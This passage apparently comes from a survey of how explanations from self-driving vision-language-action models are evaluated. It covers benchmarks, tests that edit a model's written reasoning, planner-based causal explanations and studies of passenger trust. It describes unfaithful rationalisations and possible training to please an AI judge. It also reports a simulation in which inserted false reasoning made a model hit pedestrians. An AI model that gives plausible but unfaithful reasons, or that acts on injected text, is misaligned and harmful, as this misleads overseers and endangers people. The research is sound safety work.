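GPT-4o's results on DriveBench's multiple-choice perception questions illustrate Blind Gap and Visual Gain, with still images in place of video. GPT-4o answered 59.0% of the questions correctly with images and 59.5% without them, while guessing among three options would give about 33%. Its Blind Gap is therefore about 26 points and its Visual Gain is −0.5, which suggests that the images contributed nothing to its score.

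Training can make a model much better at exploiting clues in the wording of questions. *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines multiple-choice driving questions written by software. The researchers, who work at the driverless-taxi company Zoox, trained a model on such questions, and it scored 66.9 percentage points above chance without seeing any images. After they removed the clues from the wording, its advantage over chance fell to 2.9 points.

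DriveBench tested models from 2024, but later benchmarks have found related problems in newer ones. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. Two of the models, PaliGemma and SmolVLM, each answered 66.7% of the questions about bad weather correctly. PaliGemma did about equally well whether the correct answer was yes (67.8%) or no (65.8%). SmolVLM got 85.8% of the "no" questions right but only 43.8% of the "yes" questions, because it tended to answer no whatever the picture showed. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this habit, which would be dangerous if the question were whether the car should yield.

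The six models also did little better than chance on questions containing "not", although rewording a question without changing its meaning rarely affected their answers. All six are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may well do better.

A system should decline to give a reason when it lacks the evidence for one. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) uses pairs of tests built around the same question and fact. One test includes the camera views needed to answer, while the other leaves out something essential. At the crossing, a model would be expected to answer when given the frames that show the pedestrian, and to abstain when given only frames in which the van hides the pedestrian.

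The best model without special training answered 67.3% of the questions correctly when it had enough evidence. It scored only 21.6% when it also had to abstain at the right time and point to all the relevant evidence in the images. Training on such pairs raised Gemma-4-12B's combined score to 63.3%, so the skill can be taught. A scoring system that counts every abstention as wrong would discourage this skill.

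Seeing the pedestrian and the van is not enough to tell which of them matters, so *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) divides visible objects into three groups. An object is "active" if removing it would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is "dormant" if it has no effect now but could have one within half a second, for example by stepping into the road. Anything else is a "distractor". The pedestrian would be active if the car had stopped for them, and a parked van that left plenty of room would be a distractor.

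Of 13 models tested on questions about these roles, the best got 70.6% right and four did worse than chance. Such questions come closer to scoring the reason itself than any overlap metric does. However, the correct answers describe the recorded drive as people and a language model reconstructed it from video and other data. Human reviewers had to correct 46% of the causal diagrams the language model drafted, which suggests that evaluators also find it hard to decide what caused a manoeuvre.

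### Ratings and preferences

People can judge clarity and usefulness more directly than software can. A common questionnaire is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues developed for AI systems in general. Respondents rate how much they agree that an explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals. Several of the HEADD ratings closely resemble items on this scale.

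Such a questionnaire measures readers' impressions of an explanation, and a reader could find a false reason satisfying and complete. Showing raters the video helps them catch a reason that misdescribes the street, but not one that describes the street correctly and gives the wrong cause for the car's decision.

Another method is to show people two explanations and ask which is better. This is easier than choosing a number, and it avoids the problem of people using the same rating scale differently. *UniDrive* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to evaluate a model that describes the main hazard in a scene and draws a box around it. For each of 30 difficult scenes, 25 licensed drivers aged 20 to 32 compared UniDrive's explanation with one from an older model, Video-LLaMA, with the positions randomised.

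| Question | Preferred UniDrive | Preferred Video-LLaMA | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more useful for a safe decision? | 74.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Which describes the scene more precisely? | 76.8% | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| Which AI would you trust more in your own car? | 82.0% | 12.9% | 5.1% |

The drivers clearly preferred UniDrive's explanations, but they compared them with only one competitor's. If both explanations named the wrong hazard, the drivers could still prefer one. The trust figure is also higher than the accuracy figure, so in at least 5% of comparisons the drivers trusted UniDrive more without finding it more accurate. Something other than accuracy, perhaps the style of the text, must have influenced them.

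Gao and colleagues also publish two of UniDrive's failures, one of which is close to the running example. A pedestrian was walking in the car's lane, and the correct advice was to brake and yield. UniDrive instead described a dark vehicle parked on the right and advised moving slightly and passing. The sentence is clear, and the parked vehicle was there. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fluent caption may refer to the wrong object, and that future tests should ask models to rank several hazards.

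### Predicting the next move

In an objective task, the evaluator shows people an explanation, asks them what the car will do next, and checks their answers against what it did. The task doesn't ask for their opinion of the explanation. Omeiza's quiz and Celar and Byrne's app experiments included tasks of this kind. Celar and Byrne's experiments showed that people can rate an explanation more highly even when it doesn't improve their predictions.

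The choice of scenes matters because some outcomes are easy to predict without an explanation. Almost everybody will predict that the car will pull away once the pedestrian has crossed. It is more informative to ask what the car will do if the pedestrian turns round and leaves while the van stays where it is. Someone who believes the car stopped for the pedestrian will expect it to go, while someone who believes it stopped for the van will expect it to wait. A false reason would then lead to a wrong prediction, which a satisfaction questionnaire would not reveal.

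The evaluator also needs a group that sees the same scenes without explanations, for the same reason that DriveBench needed black images. If 80% of that group and 82% of the people given explanations predict correctly, the explanations added only two percentage points.

These tasks take more work than ratings because somebody has to find or simulate the follow-up scenes. They also test only whether an explanation helps people make predictions, while an investigator may want to know what the car had detected.

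### A scoring sheet for stopping and yielding

Marking the parts of an explanation separately is a simple remedy for scores that mix everything together. The sheet below is an illustration, not an established standard. It records whether the sentence states an action, a cause and a purpose, whether the things it mentions were really there, and whether the stated reason is why the car stopped.

Suppose that engineers replayed the stop at the crossing in simulation without the waiting pedestrian, and the car drove on past the double-parked van.

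| Sentence | Action | Cause | Purpose | True of the scene? | True of the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The car is stopping because a pedestrian is waiting at the crossing." | Correct | Pedestrian | None | Yes | Yes |
| "The car is stopping to let the pedestrian cross." | Correct | None | Letting the pedestrian cross | Yes | Not settled |
| "The car is stopping because a van is parked in the lane." | Correct | Van | None | Yes | No |

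The second sentence is probably true, but the replay can't confirm it, because a driverless taxi that stopped to pick up the pedestrian would also have driven on if nobody had been there. To find out, the engineers would need the planner's record of what the stop was for.

Word overlap would rank these sentences badly. With the first sentence as the reference, the third scores 45 on BLEU-4 even though it has the wrong reason, while the second scores only 24. Both share two-thirds of their words with the reference, but the third scores higher because it keeps the phrase "because a" and is the same length as the reference.

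Adding up the columns would be a mistake. An empty "purpose" cell is fine in a message for a supervising driver who only needs to know where to look, but a "no" in the last column is a serious fault even if the sentence does well in the other columns. Evaluators could instead report each column as a percentage over a few hundred stops and allow "not settled" as an answer.

Human raters or a language model could fill in most of the sheet using only the sentence and the video. The last column requires access to the car's software or a way to rerun the stop.

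## Whether the stated reason is the one that moved the car

A video of a crossing can show that a pedestrian was waiting, but not that the car stopped for that pedestrian. To test whether it did, researchers have to change something, such as the scene or the model's written reasoning, and check whether the car's behavior changes. Four research groups did this in 2026 with driving vision-language-action models. The influence of the written reasoning on the driving varied widely between models, and it was not strongest in the models whose reasoning best matched their driving.

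### Faithful, plausible or merely consistent

A faithful explanation gives the reason that actually produced the action. Two weaker properties are easy to mistake for faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people who see the scene find it convincing, and it is consistent with the motion if the car does what the text describes. Suppose the explanation at the crossing is always "Stopping for a pedestrian":

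| What happened | Plausible? | Consistent with the motion? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stopped for the waiting pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The car stopped for the van while a pedestrian waited | Yes | Yes | No |
| The kerb was empty, but the software mistook a signpost for a person and stopped for it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A pedestrian was waiting, but the car drove on | Yes, until the car failed to stop | No | No |

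Kim and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2018 between introspective explanations and rationalisations. An introspective explanation is based on the system's internal state and should capture what caused its behaviour, whereas a rationalisation justifies the behaviour afterwards. They argued that a rationalisation may help people accept a self-driving car, but helps them less in predicting what it will do or telling it what they want.

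Their introspective explanations rely on attention, a set of weights that determines how much each part of the image contributes to the controller's output. Only regions with some weight can have affected the braking, and even a high weight doesn't prove that a region did. One version of their text generator used the controller's attention directly. Another had its own attention but was penalised during training when its weights differed from the controller's. A third had neither constraint and produced the rationalisations.

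In one clip, the controller attended to the vehicle in front, and the introspective versions generated explanations such as "because the car in front is moving slowly". The rationalising version missed that vehicle and generated "because it's turning to the right".

Shared attention makes a faithful reason more likely but does not guarantee one. The attended region could contain both the pedestrian and the van, and some attended regions have no effect on the controller. Two members of the team had previously built a filter that tests regions and discards those without an effect, and it removed about 60% of the strongly attended pixels. The 2018 model did not use this filter.

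The evaluation also could not show whether the stated reason was the one that moved the car, because the human judges had no access to what the controller had computed. They accepted the best introspective version's reasons slightly more often than the rationalisations, but even a large difference would have shown only that the introspective reasons were more plausible.

### Two tests and what they can prove

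In a driving vision-language-action model, the camera images can influence the path directly or through the written reasoning. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 allow both. One component interprets the images and writes a single sentence of reasoning. A separate path generator then uses the image features together with the stored representation of that sentence. If the path generator in practice relies only on the images, the sentence has no effect on the path, even though the model wrote it first.

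One way to test whether the stated reason affects the car's path is to edit the text. At the crossing, engineers would keep the camera images the same, replace "A pedestrian is waiting, so yield" with "The road is clear, so continue", and have the model compute the path again. As controls, they would rerun the test with the original sentence, which should change nothing, and with a paraphrase such as "Somebody is at the kerb, so give way", which should change very little. If the paraphrase moves the path as much as the opposite instruction does, the path depends on the wording and not on the meaning.

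The other test is to erase the pedestrian from the images and let the model generate both new reasoning and a new path.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text changes the path as its meaning requires | The meaning of the text influences the path | Whether the original text gave the right cause |
| Edited text leaves the path unchanged | The path did not depend on the text in this scene | Whether the text was still a correct report of what the images led the car to do |
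| Erasing the pedestrian changes both reasoning and path | The pedestrian influenced both | Whether the path depended on the text |
| Erasing the pedestrian changes only the reasoning | The car would have stopped without the pedestrian | Whether the pedestrian would have been enough to stop it without the van |
| Erasing the pedestrian changes only the path | The pedestrian influenced the path, but the text did not keep up with the images | Where the text came from |

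The van complicates the second test. If it blocks the lane, the car will stop with or without the pedestrian, even if the pedestrian triggered the braking. To separate the two causes, engineers would also have to erase the van alone, and then both the van and the pedestrian.

A stated reason can also be faithful without influencing the car. For example, a template filled in from the planner's record can correctly report why the car braked, even though it has no effect on the braking. So if editing the text doesn't change the path, the original reason may still have been right, but the connection from text to path doesn't guarantee it.

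### Editing the reasoning

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the decision in it. To change the decision, they had a language model rewrite it, negated it with a fixed template, or took a decision sentence from another scene. For each scene, they measured how far the path moved and subtracted how far a paraphrase moved it:

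effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after a paraphrase

They also blanked the cameras to show how much each model's path depends on the camera images. The table gives the average change over the whole path, in metres. The ORION results come from 799 scenes in DriveLM, and the others come from 349 real driving events in a dataset NVIDIA published.

| Model | Deleted | Filler | From another scene | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
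|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

The presence of text mattered more than its content for AutoVLA and ORION, but the content mattered more for Alpamayo 1.5. Deleting Alpamayo's reasoning moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, while changing the stated decision moved the path by about half a metre or more. This suggests that the reasoning normally repeats what the images already imply and affects the path only when it contradicts them.

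Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak because even the strongest edit had only 19% of the effect of blanking Alpamayo 1.5's cameras. That seems a little harsh, since blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. The same edit also moved the end of the path 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could put a car on the crossing instead of in front of it. A more serious limitation is that these distances don't include direction, so they show that the path moved but not that it moved as the new text required.

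Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) did measure direction in *VLADriveBench*, which tested ORION and the same two Alpamayo models in the CARLA driving simulator. They first checked whether each model's text was consistent with its driving. Within 10 metres of a crossing pedestrian, the stated and actual changes of speed were compatible 92% of the time for ORION and 47% for Alpamayo 1.5, so ORION looks much more faithful by this measure.

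The researchers then replaced ORION's reasoning on an empty road with text that described a pedestrian blocking the lane and included an instruction to stop. This made the predicted path over the next three seconds 19 cm longer on average. In full simulated drives, the same text raised the average speed from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second.

They also took one of ORION's own texts that had made it brake, even though the text recommended keeping the same speed. This text shortened the path by 43 cm when they inserted it elsewhere on the road, and by 42 cm when they shuffled its words. The word "depicts", repeated to the same length, shortened the path by 82 cm. ORION's text affects its driving, but not through its meaning. The text and the driving are usually consistent because both respond to the same images.

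Alpamayo 1.5 reacted to the meaning of inserted sentences. On an empty city road, the sentence "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened the model's predicted path over two seconds by 35 cm. A similar sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 39 cm, and one about a clear road lengthened it by 8 cm. Reinserting the model's own sentence changed nothing. The effect built up when the simulated car followed the altered paths. After 5.9 seconds, the car was 14.9 metres behind its normal position with the pedestrian text and 20.1 metres behind with the text about the stationary car.

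Alpamayo 1.5's text was often inconsistent with its driving, and much of the mismatch was a matter of timing. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the model tends to brake early, and its text still calls for braking when the car has almost no speed left to lose.

The two sentences about obstacles shortened Alpamayo-R1's path by only 4 and 7 cm. Manalu and colleagues also found the newer model, Alpamayo 1.5, more sensitive to changed decisions. It had extra training, partly to make its reasoning and driving agree, through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many outputs and receives rewards for the better ones. This may well explain the difference, but Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language-and-vision component and more training data. None of the four groups tested the newer Alpamayo 2 Super.

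### When false reasoning causes a crash

In their next experiment, which resembles the running example, Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle on the simulated road and continuously gave Alpamayo 1.5 the false reasoning that the road was clear and it should accelerate. With its own reasoning, the car always stopped. With the false reasoning, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four, but it never hit a stopped car that filled the lane.

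Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override the images when an obstacle is visually minor, but not when it dominates the view. They ran only four trials per obstacle. Alpamayo was also trained on real footage, so simulated images probably weaken its vision and exaggerate the influence of the text. The researchers treat their effect sizes as upper limits.

Even so, the experiment shows a risk of faithful reasoning. If the text helps to steer the car, a false sentence can make it hit someone. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) use the term mechanistic faithfulness for a very strict standard, under which the images may influence the path only through the reasoning. A car that met this standard could not use the images directly to correct the false text, so it would presumably have hit the stopped car as well.

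### Conflicting results on Alpamayo 1.5

In CausalDriveBench, Chembu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. They took one real scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and inserted five different pieces of reasoning: a pedestrian approaching the crossing, a red light that required emergency braking, an instruction to accelerate, a left turn and a right turn. If the reasoning mattered, the five paths should have diverged, but they stayed together, even when the researchers also hid the camera images and the record of the car's recent motion. Chembu and colleagues concluded that the path generator uses the images and the motion record "but never the rationale".

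| | Nguyen and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues | Manalu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Simulated roads, with repeated runs | One real scene | 349 real driving events |
| Inserted reasoning | Stop for a pedestrian or car; accelerate | Five texts, two of them about turning | Changed versions of the model's own decision |
| Control | Reinserting the original text | None described for this test | Reinserting the original text; a paraphrase |
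| Measurement | Distance in metres | Visible spread of plotted paths | Distance in metres |
| Result for Alpamayo 1.5 | Path 35 to 39 cm shorter after two seconds | No visible spread | Path moved by 0.48 to 0.64 m on average |

Scale may explain part of the conflict. At 8 metres per second, a car covers 16 metres in two seconds, so a 35 cm cut shortens its path by about 2%. That would be hard to see on a plot, and Chembu and colleagues give no distances for this test. Nguyen and colleagues also let the car follow its altered path, so small changes could build up, while the CausalDriveBench test used single predictions.

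The images differed too. Both groups used open roads with green lights, but Alpamayo probably interprets real camera footage better than simulated footage, which would reduce the text's potential effect.

These differences do not explain why the paths stayed close together when the images were hidden. If text matters most when visual evidence is weak, it should have had its greatest effect then. Hiding so much of the input may have made the model's output meaningless. The inserted text may also never have reached the path generator. Nguyen and colleagues ruled this out in their own test by checking that reinserted text produced exactly the same internal state as the original.

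Another result from CausalDriveBench is some evidence against the idea that text has no influence. Chembu and colleagues also asked models to plan a path for a hypothetical change to the scene, such as the light turning red. Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed essentially the same in 34% of 1,000 cases, compared with 98.7% for ORION. So text in the prompt often seemed to change Alpamayo's path, although the path moved meaningfully in the right direction in only 16.8% of cases. A prompt differs from the model's own reasoning, but Chembu and colleagues argue that both enter the model in the same way.

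On balance, the evidence suggests that the stated reasoning has a modest influence on the planned path. Manalu and colleagues tested hundreds of real events in the format that Alpamayo was built for, and changing the decision still moved the path. The single scene in CausalDriveBench shows at most that the influence can be too small to see. But Manalu and colleagues also found, in agreement with CausalDriveBench, that Alpamayo 1.5 plans almost the same path when the cameras are working and the reasoning is removed rather than changed.

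### Removing what the car says it is reacting to

Manalu and colleagues also ran the second kind of test, on the two Alpamayo models and AutoVLA. They found scenes in which a model's reasoning mentioned one removable object, such as a stopped truck, and erased that object from every camera view. They compared three image-editing tools and chose one that also removes shadows and reflections, since a pedestrian's shadow on the road could reveal the pedestrian to the model. They discarded scenes in which the object was still recognisable. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

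The new reasoning no longer mentioned the erased objects, which is encouraging because it means the text depends on what the cameras show. But the paths did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first generated "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". With the truck erased, the text changed to a nudge to the left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues judged these cases by inspection and don't report how common they were.

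They report that when AutoVLA's unedited reasoning called for moving left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%). The path matched the reasoning in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%) for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 (49%) for Alpamayo-R1, about what one would expect by chance.

AutoVLA's text is therefore very consistent with its path, but the path hardly responds to what the text says, much as with ORION. Both models would score highly on a check that only compares words with motion, including one that runs while the car is driving.

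The direction test may underrate Alpamayo, whose reasoning often describes small nudges. On a road that bends left, a car that nudges right around a truck can still end up to the left of where it started. The test also covers only steering, so it shows little about stopping and yielding.

A model that correctly identifies what matters in a scene may not plan the car's path accordingly. Across the 13 models in CausalDriveBench, accuracy on causal questions barely correlated with accuracy in predicting the car's path (−0.1). For example, a model might correctly answer that the car should stop for a pedestrian and still plan a path over the crossing.

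### Training for faithful reasoning

If the reasoning is only loosely connected to the driving, developers can try to strengthen the connection in training. Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. The two don't always improve together. On 200 examples, they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The predicted path often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

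They then trained a model called Pinocchio to detect inconsistencies between the scene, the reasoning and the path. At the crossing, its five checks would be roughly these:

1. The description mentions a pedestrian at the kerb, and the images show one.
2. The justification, "the car must yield to the pedestrian", follows from the description.
3. The chosen manoeuvre, yielding, follows from the justification.
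4. The path slows to a stop, as yielding requires.
5. The path actually gives the pedestrian room to cross, as the justification requires.

An explanation counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. Foutter and colleagues prove that a model faithful in their strict sense must pass if the checks are perfect, but note that an unfaithful model can also pass. For example, a car that stops for the van but generates a careful account of yielding to the pedestrian would pass every check.

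Pinocchio learned from labels generated by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples they checked, depending on the type of check. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a driving model on about 100,000 scenes, rewarding accurate paths and reasoning that Pinocchio rated as consistent. They compared this driving model with others that had the same starting point but different rewards, using about 20,000 scenes from Germany. None of the training data came from Germany.

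| Training | Average path error | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasoning that matches an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward for accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Training with Pinocchio made the reasoning more consistent but slightly reduced accuracy. However, Gemini both supplied the labels Pinocchio learned from and judged the final results, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. The model trained with Pinocchio described the scene correctly less often than the model trained on expert reasoning (69.2% against 76.9%), but its path matched its stated justification more often (71.1% against 64.8%).

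Foutter and colleagues also tried a reward based on how the path changed when they swapped in different reasoning, which is closer to a direct test of influence. It raised consistency to only 43.9%, barely more than rewarding accurate paths alone did, so training for influence may be different from training for consistency.

The most demanding test added hazards, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. Gemini judged whether the reasoning and the path both responded appropriately and for the same reason. The model trained with Pinocchio succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three. Both models failed in over 90% of scenes, though the hazards were AI-generated images of a kind neither had seen in training.

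The results show that training can make the model's reasoning more consistent. It is unclear whether the reasoning influenced the path more after training, because the researchers did not edit the trained model's reasoning to see whether its path would change.

Rewarding consistency may also make a model worse at causal reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% of the causal questions in CausalDriveBench correctly, while Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the same family as its language component, answered 70.6%. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward for matching reasoning to the path lowered Alpamayo's score, because it could discourage correct reasoning about situations in which the car would do something unusual. OpenREAD, a driving model that received a separate reward for correct answers, scored only 2.3 points below its own general-purpose counterpart. Their explanation is plausible,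 but it rests on comparing three driving models that also differ in other ways.

### Computing reasons from the planner

All these methods need written reasoning to inspect, but Tang and colleagues note that some models use it only in training and drive without it because generating text takes time. Another approach is to let a conventional planner choose the action, then calculate the reason from the alternatives the planner considered.

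Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this with a method called CEMA. It is based on a psychological theory that people pick out causes by imagining alternatives to what happened and noticing which factors go along with the outcome. To explain the stop at the crossing, it would work as follows:

1. **Go back in time.** CEMA returns the simulation to a moment before the car began to stop.
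2. **Simulate alternative futures.** From there, it runs the situation forward, typically 100 times. The pedestrian might cross, wait or walk away, and the car might stop or continue. For each future, CEMA records whether the car stopped and how well the planner scored the outcome for collisions, travel time and comfort.
3. **Compare the outcomes to find the purpose.** CEMA subtracts the average scores in the futures without a stop from those in the futures with one. The score with the largest difference is the main purpose.
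4. **Compare the events to find the cause.** CEMA describes each future with yes-or-no features, such as whether another road user slows down or stops. It then fits a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, that predicts from these features whether the car stops. The features with the largest weights are the main causes.
5. **Put the result into words.** A rule-based program turns the top-ranked items into a sentence.

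Suppose the car stops in 60 of the 100 futures and drives on in 40. Six of the 40 end in a collision, and each collision loses 100 points, so driving on loses an average of 15 points to collisions. Stopping loses 5 points to delay. The collision score differs more between stopping and driving on than the delay score does, so the purpose is "to avoid a collision". The pedestrian steps into the road in 56 of the 60 futures where the car stops but only 8 of the 40 where it drives on, so the pedestrian is a strong candidate for the cause.

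CEMA can thus produce both kinds of reason from the same set of futures, but it can give only purposes that the planner scores. If the planner has no score for helping pedestrians, CEMA can't generate "to let the pedestrian cross".

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on the IGP2 planner in four simulated scenarios. In one, a vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down to turn right, and the car changes lanes. When asked why the car changed lanes, CEMA generated the explanation, "It will decrease the time to goal." When asked why that was faster, it generated, "Because vehicle 1 will be slower than us."

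CEMA's reasons matched expert explanations in all four scenarios. It still found the relevant causes when the researchers increased the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20, which gave it 180 features to choose from. It also found them with far fewer than 100 simulated futures and with less accurate predictions of other vehicles. The experts had designed IGP2, and some had also worked on CEMA, so they knew how the planner was supposed to work but were not independent judges.

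In a survey, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations alongside the best explanations written by other participants. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale, but the difference was not reliable. People asked about trust after reading the explanations reported slightly more of it than those asked beforehand, but they had read both kinds, so the increase isn't due to CEMA alone.

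CEMA's explanations are more likely to be faithful than a captioning model's because CEMA examines the same planner that chose the action. However, its reasons are statistical summaries of simulated futures rather than a record of the original calculation, so CEMA may rank the causes wrongly if the simulation misrepresents how pedestrians behave.

CEMA can also miss a cause that never changes. If the van stays parked in all 100 futures, its presence can't help predict whether the car stops, so the van gets no weight even if it was the reason for stopping. To detect its effect, CEMA would need some futures in which the van drives away.

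The tests also didn't cover perception errors, because the planner had accurate information about every nearby vehicle. If the car's software had mistaken a signpost for a pedestrian, CEMA would start from that mistake and cite the pedestrian. The explanation would be faithful to the planner's decision, but an engineer would need the camera images to discover the error.

CEMA also requires a lot of preparation. The researchers chose the features by hand and translated each question into a structured query, because CEMA doesn't interpret ordinary language. It can work with any system that can simulate how a situation might continue, including a neural network, but for a model like Alpamayo, each of the 100 simulated futures would also need realistic images from every camera.

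## What stated reasons do to trust

Passengers' trust depends on how the car drives and what it tells them, because they can't edit the model's reasoning or rerun its planner. In a survey of 30 people for *What's Happening* (2025), 27 believed they would trust an automated vehicle significantly more if it could explain its actions, and 21 felt uneasy when they couldn't understand its behaviour. But the 27 were predicting their own trust, which is much weaker evidence than a measured change in trust.

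An experiment can isolate the effect of a stated reason on trust by comparing two groups whose messages differ only in whether they give a reason. If one group instead hears "The car is stopping because a pedestrian is waiting" and the other hears nothing, any difference in trust could come from the statement of the action or from hearing a voice. Few driving experiments make the first comparison.

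### Adding a reason to automatic braking

The clearest exception is the simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues. Sixty-four students aged 18 to 27 drove a 12 km course. They steered and controlled the speed themselves, but the car braked automatically when an obstacle such as debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. A voice announced the braking about a second in advance, except in the silent group.

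| | No reason | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **No action statement** | Silence | "Obstacle ahead" |
| **Action statement** | "Car is braking" | "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" |

Afterwards, the students rated how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. Those who had heard a reason, with or without the action, averaged 24.32 for acceptance, compared with 21.35 for those who had not. The paper describes this score as an average of ten-point ratings, but such an average could not exceed 10, so the figures are presumably totals for the four words. If so, giving a reason raised the average rating from about 5.3 to 6.1. Koo and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, which seems fair for "reliable" but less so for "dominant".

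The reason also affected how people drove, but only when they heard it with the action statement. Students who heard only "Car is braking" strayed over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both parts. So the result supports adding a reason to an action statement, but not giving a reason alone instead of saying nothing.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" makes drivers feel that the car is in charge, so they steer less carefully. That is plausible, but only one of six driving measures, road-edge excursions, showed a reliable effect. If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be about one in four.

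The findings about emotion are harder to interpret because the published numbers don't fit the description of the scale. Students rated how "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated" they had felt, and the paper states that higher scores mean more positive feelings. But the group it describes as least positive, which heard both parts, averaged 15.57, and the group it describes as most positive, which heard only the reason, averaged 11.75. These are most likely totals out of 30 that nobody reversed, so higher scores mean worse feelings. If so, the conclusion that the longer message bothered people still holds. The paper also reports a probability below .001 that so large an effect would arise by chance, but its test statistic implies about .02.

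"Obstacle ahead" is also a hazard warning, which is useful to someone who is steering. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't steer in response, so the gain in acceptance might be smaller at the crossing.

### Explaining before or after the manoeuvre

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car. Each person took four rides of six to eight minutes, each with three unexpected events. On one ride, the car gave no explanations. On another, it explained each manoeuvre seven seconds beforehand, for example with "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, it explained within a second after acting. On the remaining ride, it explained what it planned to do and then asked for permission.

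Every explanation gave both the action and the cause, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of stating the reason. Trust was reliably higher when the explanation came beforehand than on any of the other three rides. But when Du and colleagues averaged the "before" and "after" rides, trust was no higher than with no explanation. That average combines a format that raised trust with one that did not, but it suggests that giving an explanation is not enough by itself. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ reliably between the rides.

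The events also differed between rides, which could explain some of the difference in trust. On the silent ride, the car changed to a more efficient route, reacted to a swerving vehicle and passed a police car on the shoulder. On the "before" ride, it slowed for an oversized vehicle, avoided heavy traffic and stopped for an approaching police vehicle. A car that changes its route for no visible reason may seem less competent than one that stops for the police, regardless of what either announces.

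Asking for permission had mixed effects on trust. When participants ranked the four rides by trust, they put this one about level with the "before" ride and above the other two. But in the questionnaire they rated their trust lower than on the "before" ride and judged the car less intelligent. Perhaps asking "Emergency vehicle approaching, pull over and stop?" makes the car seem unsure what to do.

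Du and colleagues point to two earlier studies that fit their finding about timing. In one, speech before the car acted increased trust. In the other, an explanation after the car had asked the driver to take over made people feel they understood better but did not reliably increase their trust. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review from Queensland University of Technology, also recommends stating both the action and the reason before the car acts.

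*Understanding User Needs in Automated Vehicle Explanations* (2025) offers some clues about why the parts of an explanation matter. Seventeen licensed drivers in the United States watched three short videos filmed from inside an automated vehicle and then discussed them in interviews. Five heard only the action ("Rerouting"), five heard only the reason ("Severe accident ahead"), five heard both, and two heard no explanation.

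All five people who heard only the reason said it helped them make sense of the surroundings, and four felt more confident in the car. But three of them had to work out what the car was going to do. Four of the five who heard only the action found it confusing or tiring to guess the reason. Everyone who heard both liked them, although three said so much information could be overwhelming in busy places. One of the two people who heard no explanation compared the experience to being kidnapped.

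This design varies the reason separately from the action, but with five people per group and no measurements of trust, it can't show how large the effect is. It is mainly useful for suggesting that people want to connect the reason to the car's next move, a connection that "Severe accident ahead" leaves them to make themselves.

### When the stated reason is wrong

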